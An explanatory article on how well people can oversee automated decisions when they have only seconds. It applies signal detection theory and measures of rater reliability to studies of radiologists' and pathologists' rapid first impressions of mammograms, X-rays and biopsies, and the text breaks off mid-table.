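# How well people can oversee automated decisions when they have very little time

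## What a quick check involves and how it is measured

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an automated system and stepping in when its output or behaviour would cause harm. The overseer might be a doctor checking a computer's reading of a scan, or an official approving benefit decisions on a screen. Lawmakers rely on oversight as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Yet many overseers get only seconds for each decision, and some get less. What a trained person can detect in that time depends partly on human perception, which psychologists have measured closely, and partly on how organisations arrange the work.

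An emergency department might use software to check head CT scans for fresh bleeding. For each patient, the software highlights any suspect region and gives a probability of haemorrhage. If it gives a low probability, highlights nothing and leaves the patient low in the queue, the radiologist on duty has perhaps five seconds to accept the result or override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind to illustrate its definition of oversight, in which people deliberately monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it.

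Deciding whether to accept or stop the result involves at least four steps. The radiologist has to sense that something about the scan does not fit a verdict of "no bleed", find the spot, and then identify what it is, such as a small haemorrhage rather than a harmless calcium deposit. Finally, the radiologist has to override the software and move the patient up the queue.

These steps need different amounts of time, and a person can manage one and fail at the next. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) notes that viewers of a very brief image can be quite sure it contained an animal without knowing which animal or where it was. A person may also recognize a problem but be unable to act on it, like a radiologist who spots a bleed but has a broken override button. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and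 colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs sufficient knowledge of the situation and the power to change it, as well as self-control and the right intentions.

"Very little time" can mean three things. In a brief presentation, an experimenter shows material for a fixed time, usually under a second, and then removes it. Under time pressure, the material stays in view, but a deadline or quota makes people decide sooner than they would choose to. Time can also be short because there are many cases to review. A reviewer who has to clear 2,400 cases in an eight-hour shift has twelve seconds for each on average. No single case has a time limit, but spending a minute on one leaves 48 fewer seconds for the others.

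People often treat brief presentation, deadlines and high volume as the same condition, but evidence about one does not apply directly to the others. Brief presentation limits what a person can see but may leave them time to decide without hurrying. A deadline limits the time for both looking and deciding. High volume makes people tired and bored, and tempts them to settle on a standard that lets them finish the queue.

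### Why laboratories flash an image and then cover it

Much of the best evidence on fast expert judgement comes from brief presentation, and the procedure used by Raat and colleagues is a good example. Radiologists saw three images in turn, each for 500 milliseconds: a white cross in the centre of the screen, a mammogram, and a mask with the same breast outline but solid white in place of the tissue. They then moved a slider between 0 (certainly no cancer) and 100 (certainly cancer now or in the future).

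The short exposure keeps viewers from moving their eyes freely and scrutinising details. Half a second leaves time for a shift of gaze or two, but hardly for a search. The visual system keeps processing a picture after it vanishes, so half a second of picture followed by a blank screen gives the viewer somewhat more than half a second of seeing. The mask, a new image in the same place, cuts that extra processing short. Raat and colleagues had no mask for the untrained students in their comparison group because of how they had programmed the experiment. They did not count this as a flaw, since the omission could only have helped the students.

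Such a test isolates what a trained reader takes from one glance, but it is much weaker evidence about performance in a working day. The test removes the scan after half a second, whereas a radiologist in a hospital who feels uneasy can keep looking, so the laboratory figure may understate what a hurried professional achieves. Other features of the test make overstatement more likely. Raat and colleagues told their readers that half the mammograms came from women who had cancer or would develop it, a far higher share than any screening clinic sees. They asked readers to lean towards reporting cancer and put no time limit on the slider. The readers did not have to say where the problem was, no software had offered an opinion first, and no patient would suffer from a mistake.

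### Hits, false alarms and d′

Scoring a check takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the overseer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly reports as problems. Neither is very useful alone. For example, an overseer who reports every case as a problem has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Combining the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into a single "percent correct" is misleading. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from a memory test that applies directly to oversight. One person catches 84% of the targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the non-targets. Another catches 98% of the targets but raises false alarms on 50% of the non-targets. If targets and non-targets are equally common, the first person is 84% correct and the second is 74% correct. On the usual model,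 though, the two are equally good at telling the cases apart, and the second is much readier to say yes.

That claim rests on signal detection theory, which assumes that each case gives the observer an impression of wrongness that varies in strength. Faulty cases tend to leave stronger impressions than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions from each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the observer is guessing. The criterion is the strength of impression at which the observer starts reporting a problem.

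Both quantities come straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose that, over many scans, the radiologist stops 69% of the software's wrong results and 31% of its correct ones. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, d′ is about 1. The criterion c is about 0, which means the radiologist has no bias toward stopping results or letting them through. A negative c means the observer is liberal and reports problems on slight evidence, while a positive c means the observer is conservative and needs stronger evidence.

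It also helps to have a figure for sensitivity that does not depend on where the observer happens to set the criterion. If the criterion slides from one extreme to the other, the hit rate and false-alarm rate trace out a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, proves that this area has a second, more intuitive meaning. Put one faulty case and one sound case side by side, and the AUC is the probability that the observer picks out the faulty one. That gives the formula for the equal-width model. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, and because each impression contributes its own scatter, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. So

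AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76, so in roughly one pair out of four the sound case looks worse than the faulty one. A d′ of 2.5 gives about 0.96, and the mix-up happens in about one pair out of 26. Both values have real counterparts. Raat and colleagues cite an experiment on chest X-rays in which experts reached a d′ of 1.0 after a 200-millisecond glimpse and 2.5 in free viewing, when they could look for as long as they wanted.

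Running the formulas backwards shows what the two levels of sensitivity mean at the overseer's desk:

| d′ | Criterion c | Faulty decisions stopped | Sound decisions stopped | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1 (quick to stop) | 93% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | +1 (slow to stop) | 31% | 7% | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | −1 (quick to stop) | 99% | 40% | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 89% | 11% | 0.96 |
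| 2.5 | +1 (slow to stop) | 60% | 1% | 0.96 |

An overseer with a d′ of 1 who catches nearly all the faulty decisions will also stop most of the sound ones, while one who rarely stops sound decisions will miss two in three faulty ones. The balance a person strikes between these extremes depends on how common problems are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Landy notes that these factors conflict for airport baggage screeners and radiologists, because real threats are rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one is serious, which favors a low one.

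Published values of the criterion are not always directly comparable, because they are not all measured from the same point. Wixted measures c from the midpoint between the two curves, while Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the curve for sound cases. Landy's worked example, with 47 hits in 60 and 21 false alarms in 60, therefore has a criterion of 0.385 by Landy's convention and about −0.2 by Wixted's. The d′ is 1.17 under both.

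Small samples cause a bigger problem. An overseer who saw three faulty decisions in a month and caught all three has a hit rate of 100%, which has an infinite z-score. The standard correction, described by Wixted, subtracts half a case from the hits, so three out of three becomes 83%. This makes the calculation possible, but three cases are still weak evidence of how well someone catches faulty decisions.

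The equal-width assumption can also fail, because faulty decisions may well vary more than sound ones, from blatant to barely visible. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a more general formula, AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the distance between the peaks and σ is the spread of the faulty cases relative to the sound ones. If the peaks stay one unit apart and the faulty cases spread twice as widely as the sound ones, the AUC drops from 0.76 to 0.67. Researchers who collect graded ratings, as Raat and colleagues did with their slider, can avoid the problem by measuring the AUC directly from the ratings.

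### Oversight as error detection

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people detect faint tones and dim lights, and radiology adopted it decades ago. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for oversight as well. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They treat errors as the signal and sound outputs as the noise. Features of the task, the system and the person can change an overseer's sensitivity (how well they tell errors from sound outputs), their readiness to report an error, or both.

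The proposal is useful in practice because it separates how well people spot mistakes from how readily they object. Suppose a hospital trains its radiologists to be more critical of the software, and overrides double. The radiologists may have become better at spotting mistakes, or they may have become quicker to object, with the same d′ as before, and be stopping more sound results along with the faulty ones. Managers cannot tell which from the override count alone, so someone has to establish which of the stopped results, and which of the accepted ones, were wrong. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how the design of the displayed information affects people who check facts extracted by an AI system.

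The account covers the four steps unevenly. A yes-or-no score measures whether the overseer sensed a problem and reported it. It counts a hit even when the radiologist stops the right scan because of a harmless shadow and never sees the bleed. Localisation (saying where the problem is) needs a separate score, and so does whether the override arrived in time to help.

Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy. If the software misses a haemorrhage, a later scan or an operation can show that it was wrong. If a hiring system rejects an applicant, her file may not settle whether the rejection was unfair, and two careful people may reasonably disagree. Langer and colleagues therefore say that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring example from that work in which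 two groups have selection rates of 0.30 and 0.40. An overseer who expects equal rates will report a problem, while one who tolerates a gap of ten percentage points will not, though both have read the numbers correctly. An overseer also cannot see such a gap in a single application, because it exists only across many decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, can be hard to prove in law. To prove that an overseer fell into it, one would want to know the correct decision, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions.

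*Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a series of studies of gender bias in company decisions, found that the amount of harm an outcome caused had only a small effect on how well observers told discriminatory decisions from fair ones, but a large effect on how readily they reported discrimination. The studies attribute the change in reporting to the standard of fairness that observers adopted. If people overseeing a hiring system behave the same way, their hit rate for unfair decisions could rise or fall with the stakes of the job while their ability to recognise unfairness barely changes. An organisation that wants to measure the hit rate has to write its standard down before the test, because some of the same hits would be false alarms under a different standard.

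## What medical experts detect in half a second, and how consistently

In Kundel and Nodine's 1975 chest X-ray experiment, "Interpreting chest radiographs without visual search", experts reached a d′ of 1.0 after a 200-millisecond glimpse, which was too short for them to move their eyes around the lungs. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as radiologists noticing more than 70% of the abnormalities. That figure alone makes their performance look better than it was, because at a d′ of 1 a radiologist who notices 70% of abnormalities also calls nearly a third of normal X-rays abnormal.

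Other researchers got similar scores from chest X-rays in the 1980s. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Oestmann in which three experienced readers reached a d′ of about 0.8 after 250 milliseconds. Results from three experienced readers cannot show whether the skill is common among radiologists or whether it comes from training.

In 2013 researchers published a much larger experiment, with 55 radiologists and 38 cytologists, the specialists who examine cells under a microscope. All had at least five years of experience, with the radiologists averaging 18 years and the cytologists 21. The radiologists saw 100 mammograms, each showing both breasts side by side. The cytologists saw 120 photographs of Pap tests, which are samples of cells from the cervix. After each image, they rated how abnormal it was from 0 to 100.

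Half of the images were abnormal, and the abnormalities were subtle. The abnormal mammograms showed faint masses or distorted tissue, averaging 18 millimetres across. Some came from an earlier screening round, when the original reader had judged them normal, and the cancer was found only a year or two later. In the abnormal Pap tests, the abnormal area averaged 19% of the image.

Exposures ranged from 250 to 2,000 milliseconds. Every cytologist saw some images for 250 milliseconds and others for 1,000, but different groups of radiologists saw different exposures, so the radiologists' figures don't show how the same people perform with more time. The d′ columns below are calculated from each AUC by inverting the equal-width formula.

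| Exposure | Radiologists, AUC | Equivalent d′ | Cytologists, AUC | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 500 ms | 0.65 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 750 ms | 0.65 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1,000 ms | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 ms | 0.72 | 0.8 | – | – |

Both groups did better than chance at every exposure, even at 250 milliseconds, when the radiologists had no time to look deliberately at each breast in turn. The cytologists did clearly better with a full second. For the radiologists, the difference between 250 and 1,000 milliseconds was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The cytologists effectively had slightly more time than stated, because a black screen followed each photograph instead of a mask.

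Later papers usually quote this experiment as finding a d′ of about 1 for the radiologists and about 1.2 for the cytologists. Raat and colleagues, for example, give the 250-millisecond result for mammograms as about 1. The original researchers calculated d′ by counting every rating above 50 as a report of an abnormality. The AUC, which uses the whole rating scale, implies a d′ closer to 0.5. Part of the gap may come from the equal-width model, which does not always describe such ratings well. When Raat and colleagues plotted their own readers' results, they got curves where the model predicts straight lines.

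Whichever model is right, an AUC of 0.64 means that a radiologist who glimpsed pairs of mammograms, one abnormal and one normal, would rate the normal one higher in about 36 of 100 pairs. A d′ of 1 in the equal-width model would mean 24 of 100. Anyone using the 2013 result to argue for quick checks should probably start from the higher error rate.

### Training makes the difference

The same experiment included 60 people with no medical training. After a short tutorial, half of them saw the mammograms and half saw the Pap tests. Their d′ values were about 0.23 and 0.25 respectively, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Raat and colleagues also found that 23 psychology students performed at chance, both after half a second and when they could look for as long as they liked. More time did not help the students because they did not know what an abnormal breast looks like.

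Some medical education does not seem to be enough to detect abnormalities in half a second. Bilalić and colleagues compared 16 radiologists, each of whom had examined more than 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. Everyone saw 48 chest X-rays for 500 milliseconds each and another 48 for 200 milliseconds each, and half of each set was abnormal. The students performed at chance at both exposures. The radiologists were well above chance at 200 milliseconds and improved at 500, reaching a d′ of about 1.5.

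In the same test, half of the X-rays appeared upside down. An upside-down X-ray contains the same information, but the radiologists did markedly worse with these, and the extra 300 milliseconds no longer helped them. The students did equally badly either way up. The radiologists' skill therefore depended on chest X-rays looking the way they normally do at work. Bilalić and colleagues also cite earlier research in which radiologists did no better than people with little or no radiological training when the pictures showed everyday scenes or objects, so the skill does not make them quick observers in general.

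In a second task, a small red star marked one spot for a second before each X-ray appeared, and the viewer had to decide whether the tissue there was a nodule, a small rounded growth. The star appeared equally often over nodules and harmless tissue, so it gave no hint of the answer. Radiologists reached a d′ of about 1.7, and the medical students now did clearly better than chance, even at 200 milliseconds. The gap between the two groups shrank from a d′ of about 1 to about 0.6. Some of the students' success may be because a nodule is an easy shape to learn, but much of the first task's difficulty evidently came from having to judge a whole chest at once.

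### Scans in slices and skin biopsies

Mammograms and chest X-rays are single flat pictures, whereas many modern scans are stacks of slices that the doctor scrolls through. Treviño and Turkbey (2020), in *Rapid perceptual processing in two- And three-dimensional prostate images*, noted that researchers had shown rapid detection only in static two-dimensional images, and studied it in prostate scans. Raat and colleagues include prostate images among those in which experts reliably detect abnormality at a glance. In *Image perception*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the neuroscientist Robert Alexander gives a speed of as little as 48 milliseconds per slice for stacks of 26 MRI slices, or about 1.25 seconds for the whole prostate.

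Wu, D'Ardenne and colleagues (2019), in *Gist processing in digital breast tomosynthesis*, used the same approach for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. It finds more than an ordinary mammogram but takes longer to read. Sixteen radiologists watched videos of single breasts, lasting 1.5 seconds on average, and rated each from "certainly normal" to "certainly recall". Their ratings were better than chance, even for cases where they could not locate the problem. Radiologists with more experience of tomosynthesis did better.

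Pathologists seem to have a similar ability. In *Melanoma in the Blink of an Eye* (2021), twelve pathologists saw 48 slides of skin biopsies for half a second each and decided whether each slide contained invasive melanoma, a skin cancer. The paper reports high sensitivity (the share of invasive melanomas they caught) and specificity (the share of other slides they correctly cleared). Unlike most radiologists in such experiments, they could also often point to the right region. Ten of the twelve were still residents or fellows, so decades of practice are not always necessary. But with only twelve participants, one pathologist's unusually good or bad results can shift the average.

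The finding has also held up for some mammograms with no visible cancer. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists images that included apparently normal mammograms from women in whom screening later found cancer.

Together, the experiments make it hard to dismiss the first impression as a quirk of one image set or one hospital. However, disease was more common in them than in ordinary work. Half of the images were abnormal in the 2013 experiment, in the one by Bilalić and colleagues, and for the readers Raat and colleagues tested. Participants who expect half of the images to be abnormal are in a different frame of mind than they would be at work.

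### The same mammogram seven weeks later

Averaged over dozens of radiologists, first impressions contain some information. But an overseer is usually one person looking at one case, and an ability that shows up in the average might be too erratic to rely on in a single decision. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* by asking radiologists to do the same task twice.

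They recruited 39 doctors, 36 of them radiologists, each of whom read more than 2,000 mammograms a year. Every reader saw the same 160 mammograms in two sessions about seven weeks apart, in a new random order each time. The half-second exposure, the mask and the unhurried rating from 0 to 100 were the same as in the experiment by Raat and colleagues.

The 160 images came in four groups of 40, and only the first came from women who stayed healthy. It showed normal breasts that were still normal at the next screening. The second group showed biopsy-confirmed cancers that were hard to detect, because one of the two doctors who originally read each image had missed the tumour. The other two groups were earlier mammograms from women who were diagnosed at a later screening. The experts could see a sign in hindsight in one of these groups but not in the other.

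The average AUC for telling cancers from normal breasts was 0.73 in the first session and 0.72 in the second. Readers did worse on the earlier mammograms, with AUCs of about 0.6 where a sign was visible in hindsight and between 0.54 and 0.59 where it was not. Individual readers' AUCs on the cancers ranged from 0.47, no better than chance, to 0.87.

The near-identical averages might suggest that the readers were giving the same answers both times. They were not. To measure how far each reader's ratings matched, Gandomkar and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Ratings differ partly because the images differ and partly for other reasons, such as a moment's inattention or a reader's personal taste. The ICC is the share that comes from the images:

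ICC = variance between images / (variance between images + all other variance)

An ICC of 1 means that the rating depends entirely on the image, and an ICC of 0 means that the image makes no consistent difference. Researchers often treat 0.6 as the minimum for a usable measurement, 0.75 as good and 0.9 as excellent. The median ICC between a reader's two sessions was 0.52. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, and only three exceeded 0.7. According to the paper's text, no reader reached 0.75, but the results table lists a best value of 0.756, so one reader may have just reached it.

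Agreement between different readers was much worse, with an ICC of 0.31. It helps to turn these numbers into decisions. Suppose that a reader flags the half of the images that look most suspicious, and that the ratings follow a bell curve. The chance that two sets of ratings with correlation r put the same image on the same side of the line is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The correlation of 0.52 between sessions means that a reader makes the same choice both times for about 67% of the images. The correlation of 0.31 between readers means that two readers agree on about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. If an emergency radiologist who glances at a scan and accepts the software's verdict were as inconsistent as these readers, they would reverse many of those decisions on a second glance.

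Comparing the two ICCs also shows roughly where the variation in ratings comes from. About 31% comes from something in the image that readers respond to in common. Another 21% or so comes from responses that the same reader repeats on a second viewing but colleagues don't share. The remaining half changes from one viewing to the next.

The paper also reports kappa, a measure of agreement for ratings that fall into categories. It subtracts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

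κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two readers each flag half of the images, they would agree on about half by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Gandomkar and colleagues sorted the 0–100 ratings into six bands and used a weighted kappa, which counts ratings in nearby bands as partial agreement. The median was 0.48 for the same reader across the two sessions and 0.35 for pairs of different readers, and the worst pair scored slightly below zero.

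Fleiss's kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two people, was 0.106 for all the readers together. This is far below 0.35, but the standard form of Fleiss's kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement. The ICC is the fairer summary for a rating scale this fine, though it is still a poor result.

This is consistent with the steady AUC, because a reader can catch about the same number of cancers in each session while catching different ones. The AUC didn't depend mainly on a few obvious cancers. When Gandomkar and colleagues removed the quarter of the cancers with the highest average ratings, the median AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.70. The readers also didn't converge on the same images. Only four of the 40 cancers ranked among a session's 40 most suspicious images in more than three-quarters of the sessions. Most cancers gave off some signal, but whether a given reader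 picked it up on a given day was partly luck.

This result is awkward for anyone who tests overseers. A reviewer who stops 70% of faulty decisions in both March and May appears dependable, and that may be good enough over a large number of cases. But an individual patient has no assurance that the reviewer would judge their scan the same way twice.

### Are some people reliably good at it?

A hospital could select the best readers if the ability differed between people but stayed stable in each person. There is some evidence that it does, since readers with a high AUC for the cancers in the first session tended to have a high one in the second (correlation 0.62). Gandomkar and colleagues labelled roughly the top third "gist experts" and compared them with the others.

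The gist experts were more consistent than the other readers, with a median within-reader ICC of 0.63 against 0.50. Some of that difference was expected, because random variation in a reader's ratings lowers both accuracy and consistency, so picking the most accurate readers also tends to pick the most consistent ones. The experts hardly agreed with one another any more than the other readers did (ICC of 0.32 against 0.30), so they were not all seeing the same thing.

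Experience did little to identify the gist experts. Years spent reading mammograms had no meaningful relation to accuracy, and weekly caseload and the number of biopsies performed were only weakly related to it, with correlations of about 0.3. The clearest difference was that gist experts spent a median of about 25% of their time on diagnostic mammograms, which are taken to investigate a suspected problem rather than for routine screening, against 2.5% for the others. That makes sense, because diagnostic work exposes a reader to far more disease. However, the researchers compared the groups on 18 characteristics, which gave about a 7% chance that at least one difference would look this striking by accident.

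Skill at ordinary reading does not identify the people who are good at very fast checks either. Gandomkar and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which radiologists' accuracy under normal viewing conditions had no correlation with their accuracy after half a second. An employer who needs people to make very fast checks would have to test them on that task more than once, since one session predicts the next only moderately well.

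### When nothing looks wrong

An overseer who glances at a case and feels uneasy can look again, but with a decent automated system, overseers more often feel nothing and move on. Gandomkar and colleagues tested how informative each reaction was by taking the 20 images that a reader rated highest in each session and the 20 rated lowest. Picking 20 images at random would give, on average, five from each of the four groups.

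Of the 20 highest-rated images, an average of 11 were cancers and only two were normal, so a strong sense that something was wrong deserved attention. The 20 lowest-rated images included an average of five cancers and four normal breasts, a difference small enough to be chance. The images that readers felt most confident were normal were therefore as likely to show cancer as images picked at random. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists who sense nothing abnormal should keep searching.

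A strong impression is probably less informative in practice than it was in these results. The researchers left out harmless lumps and normal images that look suspicious, both of which are common in a clinic. Some of them might well trigger the same unease. Including them would not make the cancers that looked clean any easier to detect.

An emergency department radiologist who briefly checks the software's "no bleed" verdict and feels no alarm is relying on the weaker of the two signals. If the same holds for head scans as for mammograms, the lack of alarm adds little to the software's verdict.

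### Averaging several first impressions

Since so much of a single rating is noise, one remedy is to ask several people and average their answers. The readers' common response to the image survives the averaging, while their individual errors partly cancel out. With an ICC of 0.31, the common part makes up 0.31 of the variance of one reader's rating and everything else makes up 0.69. Averaging k readers leaves the first number alone and divides the second by k. Rearranged, that gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it:

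R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the ICC for one reader and R is the reliability of the average. For four readers, R is 1.24/1.93, or about 0.64. For ten it is 3.10/3.79, or about 0.82. Reaching the "good" level of 0.75 takes seven readers, and reaching 0.9 takes about 20.

Gandomkar and colleagues' data can be used to check the formula, which predicts a reliability of about 0.95 for the average of all 39 readers. When the researchers averaged the 39 ratings for each image and compared the two sessions, the ICC was 0.96. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 39 people took part both times and brought their personal tastes with them, but it does show that the averaged impression is a stable property of the image. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* describes using a computer to predict that impression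 from measurements of the image itself.

The formula assumes that the readers are about equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If the second radiologist can see the first one's rating, or if they have all just read the same software verdict, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the average will be less reliable than the formula predicts. Four ratings from one radiologist can't replace one rating from each of four radiologists, because averaging them reduces moment-to-moment noise but not that radiologist's personal biases.

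High reliability also does not guarantee accuracy. If every reader mistook dense breast tissue for disease, their average rating would be consistent but wrong. *Investigating the potential of a gist-sensitive computer-aided detection tool* (2020) measured how pooling affects accuracy by comparing the first impressions of 53 readers, individually and averaged, with the patients' real outcomes. Individual readers' AUCs averaged 0.643 and ranged from 0.492 to 0.794. The average of all 53 ratings had an AUC of 0.760.

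In the equal-width model, averaging the 53 readers raised d′ from about 0.5 to about 1.0. If their errors had been fully independent, it would have risen about sevenfold, since the gain grows with the square root of the number of readers. The readers must have shared many of their mistakes, and averaging more readers would not remove those shared mistakes. At least one reader, with an AUC of 0.794, did better alone than the whole group combined, although nobody could have known in advance who that would be.

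The same researchers then combined the pooled impression with the output of two deep-learning tools for reading mammograms. One tool's AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.847 and the other's from 0.814 to 0.897. The margins of error overlapped, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Adding a single reader's ratings was less dependable, but it improved at least one of the tools for 45 of the 53 readers.

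## What the first impression is based on, and why it rarely says where

Radiologists sometimes report that a mammogram looked bad the moment it appeared, before they had found anything specific wrong with it. They may have glimpsed the tumour without realising it, or disease may change the look of the whole breast in a way that an experienced reader notices without seeing a tumour. The difference matters to an overseer because only a glimpse of the tumour would indicate where it is.

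### Two accounts of the first glance

Vision researchers' account of how people see ordinary scenes fits the second possibility. When a picture appears, the visual system registers simple features such as colour, size and orientation across all of it at once. Two pathways then use these features. The selective pathway combines them into objects and recognises one object, or a very few, at a time, with attention determining which comes next. Meanwhile, the non-selective pathway computes summaries of the whole picture, such as the average orientation of its lines or the average size of its objects. People can often use these summaries to tell a city from a landscape without recognising any building or tree.

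Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) apply this account to mammograms in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They propose that experts learn which overall patterns of tissue go with cancer. In half a second, the non-selective pathway can register such a pattern, while the selective pathway has time for perhaps two deliberate looks. The reader therefore senses that something is wrong without knowing where.

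In the older models, by contrast, the first look already provides information about location. In Swensson's two-stage model of 1980, as Raat and colleagues describe it, the first stage picks out features worth examining and the second searches those places. In Nodine and Kundel's global-focal model of 1987, the reader compares the image with a schema, a mental template built from earlier images, and then looks closely wherever the two differ. A later version, the holistic model, adds that the reader also scans the rest of the image for anything the first look missed.

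Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with everyday scenes. If you glance at a shelf of textbooks, you can tell that you probably won't find a romance novel there, but not where any particular book is. In a kitchen, a glance is enough to know where to look for the toaster.

Eye-tracking gives the older models some support. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) cites an experiment in which experts looked directly at 67% of breast cancers within a second. But a second allows several eye movements, so some of those experts may have found the cancer by searching quickly rather than by following their first impression.

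### Taking information out of the mammogram

Evans and colleagues tried to find out what the first impression depends on by removing parts of the image. They tested 49 breast radiologists in four experiments, showing each image for half a second and then a mask. The abnormal mammograms showed subtle masses or architectural distortions, where the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern without forming a distinct lump. In the first three experiments, the radiologists also had to click on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if they thought there was none.

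| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts of one woman, one with a lesion | 1.14 |
| A breast with a lesion, paired with a healthy woman's breast | 0.66 |
| A breast with a lesion, paired with another patient's lesion-free breast | 0.40 |
| A breast with a lesion, alone | 1.16 |
| The opposite, lesion-free breast of a patient, alone | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, unfiltered | 1.06 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
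| Both breasts, fine detail removed | 0.26 |
| A small piece of a patient's breast without the lesion | 0.33–0.40 |

Radiologists routinely compare the left and right breasts, so they might have been reacting to a mismatch between the two. Pairing breasts from different women made the normal images mismatched too, and performance dropped but stayed above chance. The radiologists also did as well with one breast as with a natural pair, so a mismatch may help but isn't necessary.

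The filtered images test whether readers rely on coarse or fine patterns. Fineness is measured in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes in one degree of the viewer's field of view. One filter kept only patterns coarser than 2 cycles per degree, which left a blurred breast with its overall shape and larger bright areas, and readers did poorly. The other kept only patterns finer than 6 cycles per degree, and readers did about as well as with the originals. The signal they respond to is therefore mostly in the fine texture, not in the outline of the breast or in large pale patches.

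Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested four milder filters with 34 radiologists. Removing patterns coarser than 0.5 or 1.5 cycles per degree improved performance on mammograms taken years before a visible cancer, without lowering overall performance. Cut-offs of 1 and 2 did lower overall performance. It is hard to see why a cut-off of 1 would do more harm than one of 1.5, so the benefit needs replication before anyone builds these filters into a display.

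Breast density was another possible explanation, because women with dense breasts, which contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, have a higher risk of cancer. In the 2016 experiments, other radiologists rated the density of each image, and their ratings barely correlated with the readers' ratings of abnormality. This doesn't rule density out, because a reader using density alone could have done about as well on the lesion-free breasts as the real readers did. The small pieces of tissue provide better evidence, because the readers could still separate patients from healthy women, while density ratings did no better than chance (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.49).

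The lesion-free breasts and pieces of tissue also rule out a lucky glimpse of the lesion, since there was none to glimpse. Evans and colleagues checked whether such weak evidence could add up to the performance they saw with whole breasts. Each piece covered about an eighth of a breast. If the eight pieces provided independent evidence, sensitivity would grow with the square root of their number:

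d′ (whole breast) = √8 × d′ (one piece)

This gives about 0.9 to 1.1. Readers scored close to that on breasts with lesions, but only 0.59 on the lesion-free breast, which is the fairer comparison. Two or three independent pieces would give about 0.59. Perhaps neighbouring pieces mostly repeat the same evidence, or perhaps nobody can take in a whole breast in half a second as thoroughly as one small piece.

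Judging by the same numbers, the lesion itself also seems to have contributed something. Lesion-free pieces from the affected breast and the opposite breast were equally informative, so the change in texture seems about equally strong on both sides. But readers did much better with the affected breast (1.16 against 0.59), and the obvious difference between the two is the lesion.

Even so, the radiologists could not reliably click on the abnormality. Their best localisation score was 21%, compared with about 18% for random clicks. They also did no better than chance in the experiment with single breasts, where random clicks would have scored 6%. They did not click more accurately when they were more confident that the image was abnormal.

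### Mammograms taken years before the diagnosis

If cancer is accompanied by a change in texture across both breasts, the change might appear before the tumour does. Brennan and colleagues tested this with 200 images of single breasts, in five groups of 40. They calculated how well each of their 23 readers could tell each group of patients from healthy women. The d′ values below come from the equal-width formula.

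| Mammograms compared with those of healthy women | Median AUC | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| Opposite breast of a woman with cancer | about 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Two years before diagnosis, sign visible in hindsight | about 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Two years before diagnosis, no visible sign | 0.55 | 0.2 |

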